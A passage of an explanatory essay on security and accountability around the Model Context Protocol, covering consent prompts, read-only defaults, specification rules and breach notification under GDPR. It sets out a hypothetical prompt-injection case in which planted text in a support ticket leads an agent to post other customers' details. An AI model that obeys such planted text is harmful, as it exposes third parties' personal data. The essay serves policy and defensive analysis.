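Vendors can reply that every extra consent screen teaches people to click without reading. The Model Context Protocol's guidance addresses this by letting servers request related permissions together, which reduces the number of prompts. An impatient developer may also give up on the sign-in and paste in an API key with full access, which would be worse than using a moderately broad token.

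The better default probably depends on the product. People often connect an agent to a database just to ask questions about the data, so starting in read-only mode would inconvenience few of them, and three database vendors already do this. A support desk that buys an agent to answer tickets will turn off read-only mode on the first day, so a more useful default there would be letting the agent draft replies but not send them.

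### Should the protocol require more?

The NSA describes MCP's original design as "flexible and underspecified". It objects that authorization is optional and that the core specification has no binding rules on when tokens expire or how to revoke them. The best argument for stricter rules is that careless developers skip whatever is optional. Doing so can expose sensitive data, such as the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found on an open server.

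Many servers do not need a login because they publish open data or run on one person's machine. SecurityWeek argues that the July revision did not make the protocol itself more vulnerable, and that the growing attack surface is in the servers built on it. If that is right, adding rules to the specification would leave most of the problem unaddressed.

Software may not follow a new rule right away. MCP's own TypeScript library took more than a year to offer the audience check that the specification required. The maintainers tend to recommend a practice first and require it later, once enough software supports it. They plan to do this with the rule that authorization servers identify themselves in their responses. MCP also adopted a policy in July that gives developers at least 12 months before a deprecated feature is removed.

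This approach is slow, but a requirement that half the software can't meet would mostly produce servers that don't comply. The maintainers could achieve more by building the existing rules into their libraries. Developers who overlook a rule in the specification will still notice a library update that stops their server from working, such as the TypeScript fix for the leak between clients.

### Who has to tell the customer about a leak?

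None of the documents in the table requires a vendor to tell customers about an incident, let alone sets a deadline for doing so. When the vendor's own server is at fault, as at Asana and Mittwald, few people would dispute that the vendor should notify customers. The duty is much harder to assign when planted text misleads an agent and every part of the server works as designed.

Suppose a stranger's ticket makes a support manager's agent post other customers' details in a reply. The vendor can argue that it received a valid call from an authorised user and could not have known that the manager didn't want the reply sent. The manager's company also knows whose details the reply exposed and how to reach them.

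A company may never find out that someone has planted text in the data its agent reads. The vendor has the access logs and can compare many tenants, so it might notice the same planted text in a hundred support desks, while each desk would see only one odd reply. If the vendor detects such a pattern and doesn't tell its other customers, they remain exposed.

The AI company may have the fullest record. According to the older Anthropic FAQ, Anthropic's telemetry includes everything that passes into a tool call and everything the server returns. Its software also has the manager's original request, so the company could compare that request with what the agent did. Many companies would object on privacy grounds to an AI laboratory searching their business records for signs of trouble, even with good intentions.

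Existing law sets part of the baseline for reporting breaches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides how personal data is used must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A supplier that handles the data for that organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay. But each duty begins only when the organisation or supplier becomes aware of the breach, and a leak through an agent may go unnoticed because it can look like an ordinary reply to a ticket.

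It therefore seems reasonable for the manager's company to notify the people affected, and for the vendor and the AI company to report suspicious patterns to that company and hand over their records quickly. A customer can ask for those commitments in a contract before connecting an agent, but a small company that signs up online will probably have to accept the vendor's terms.
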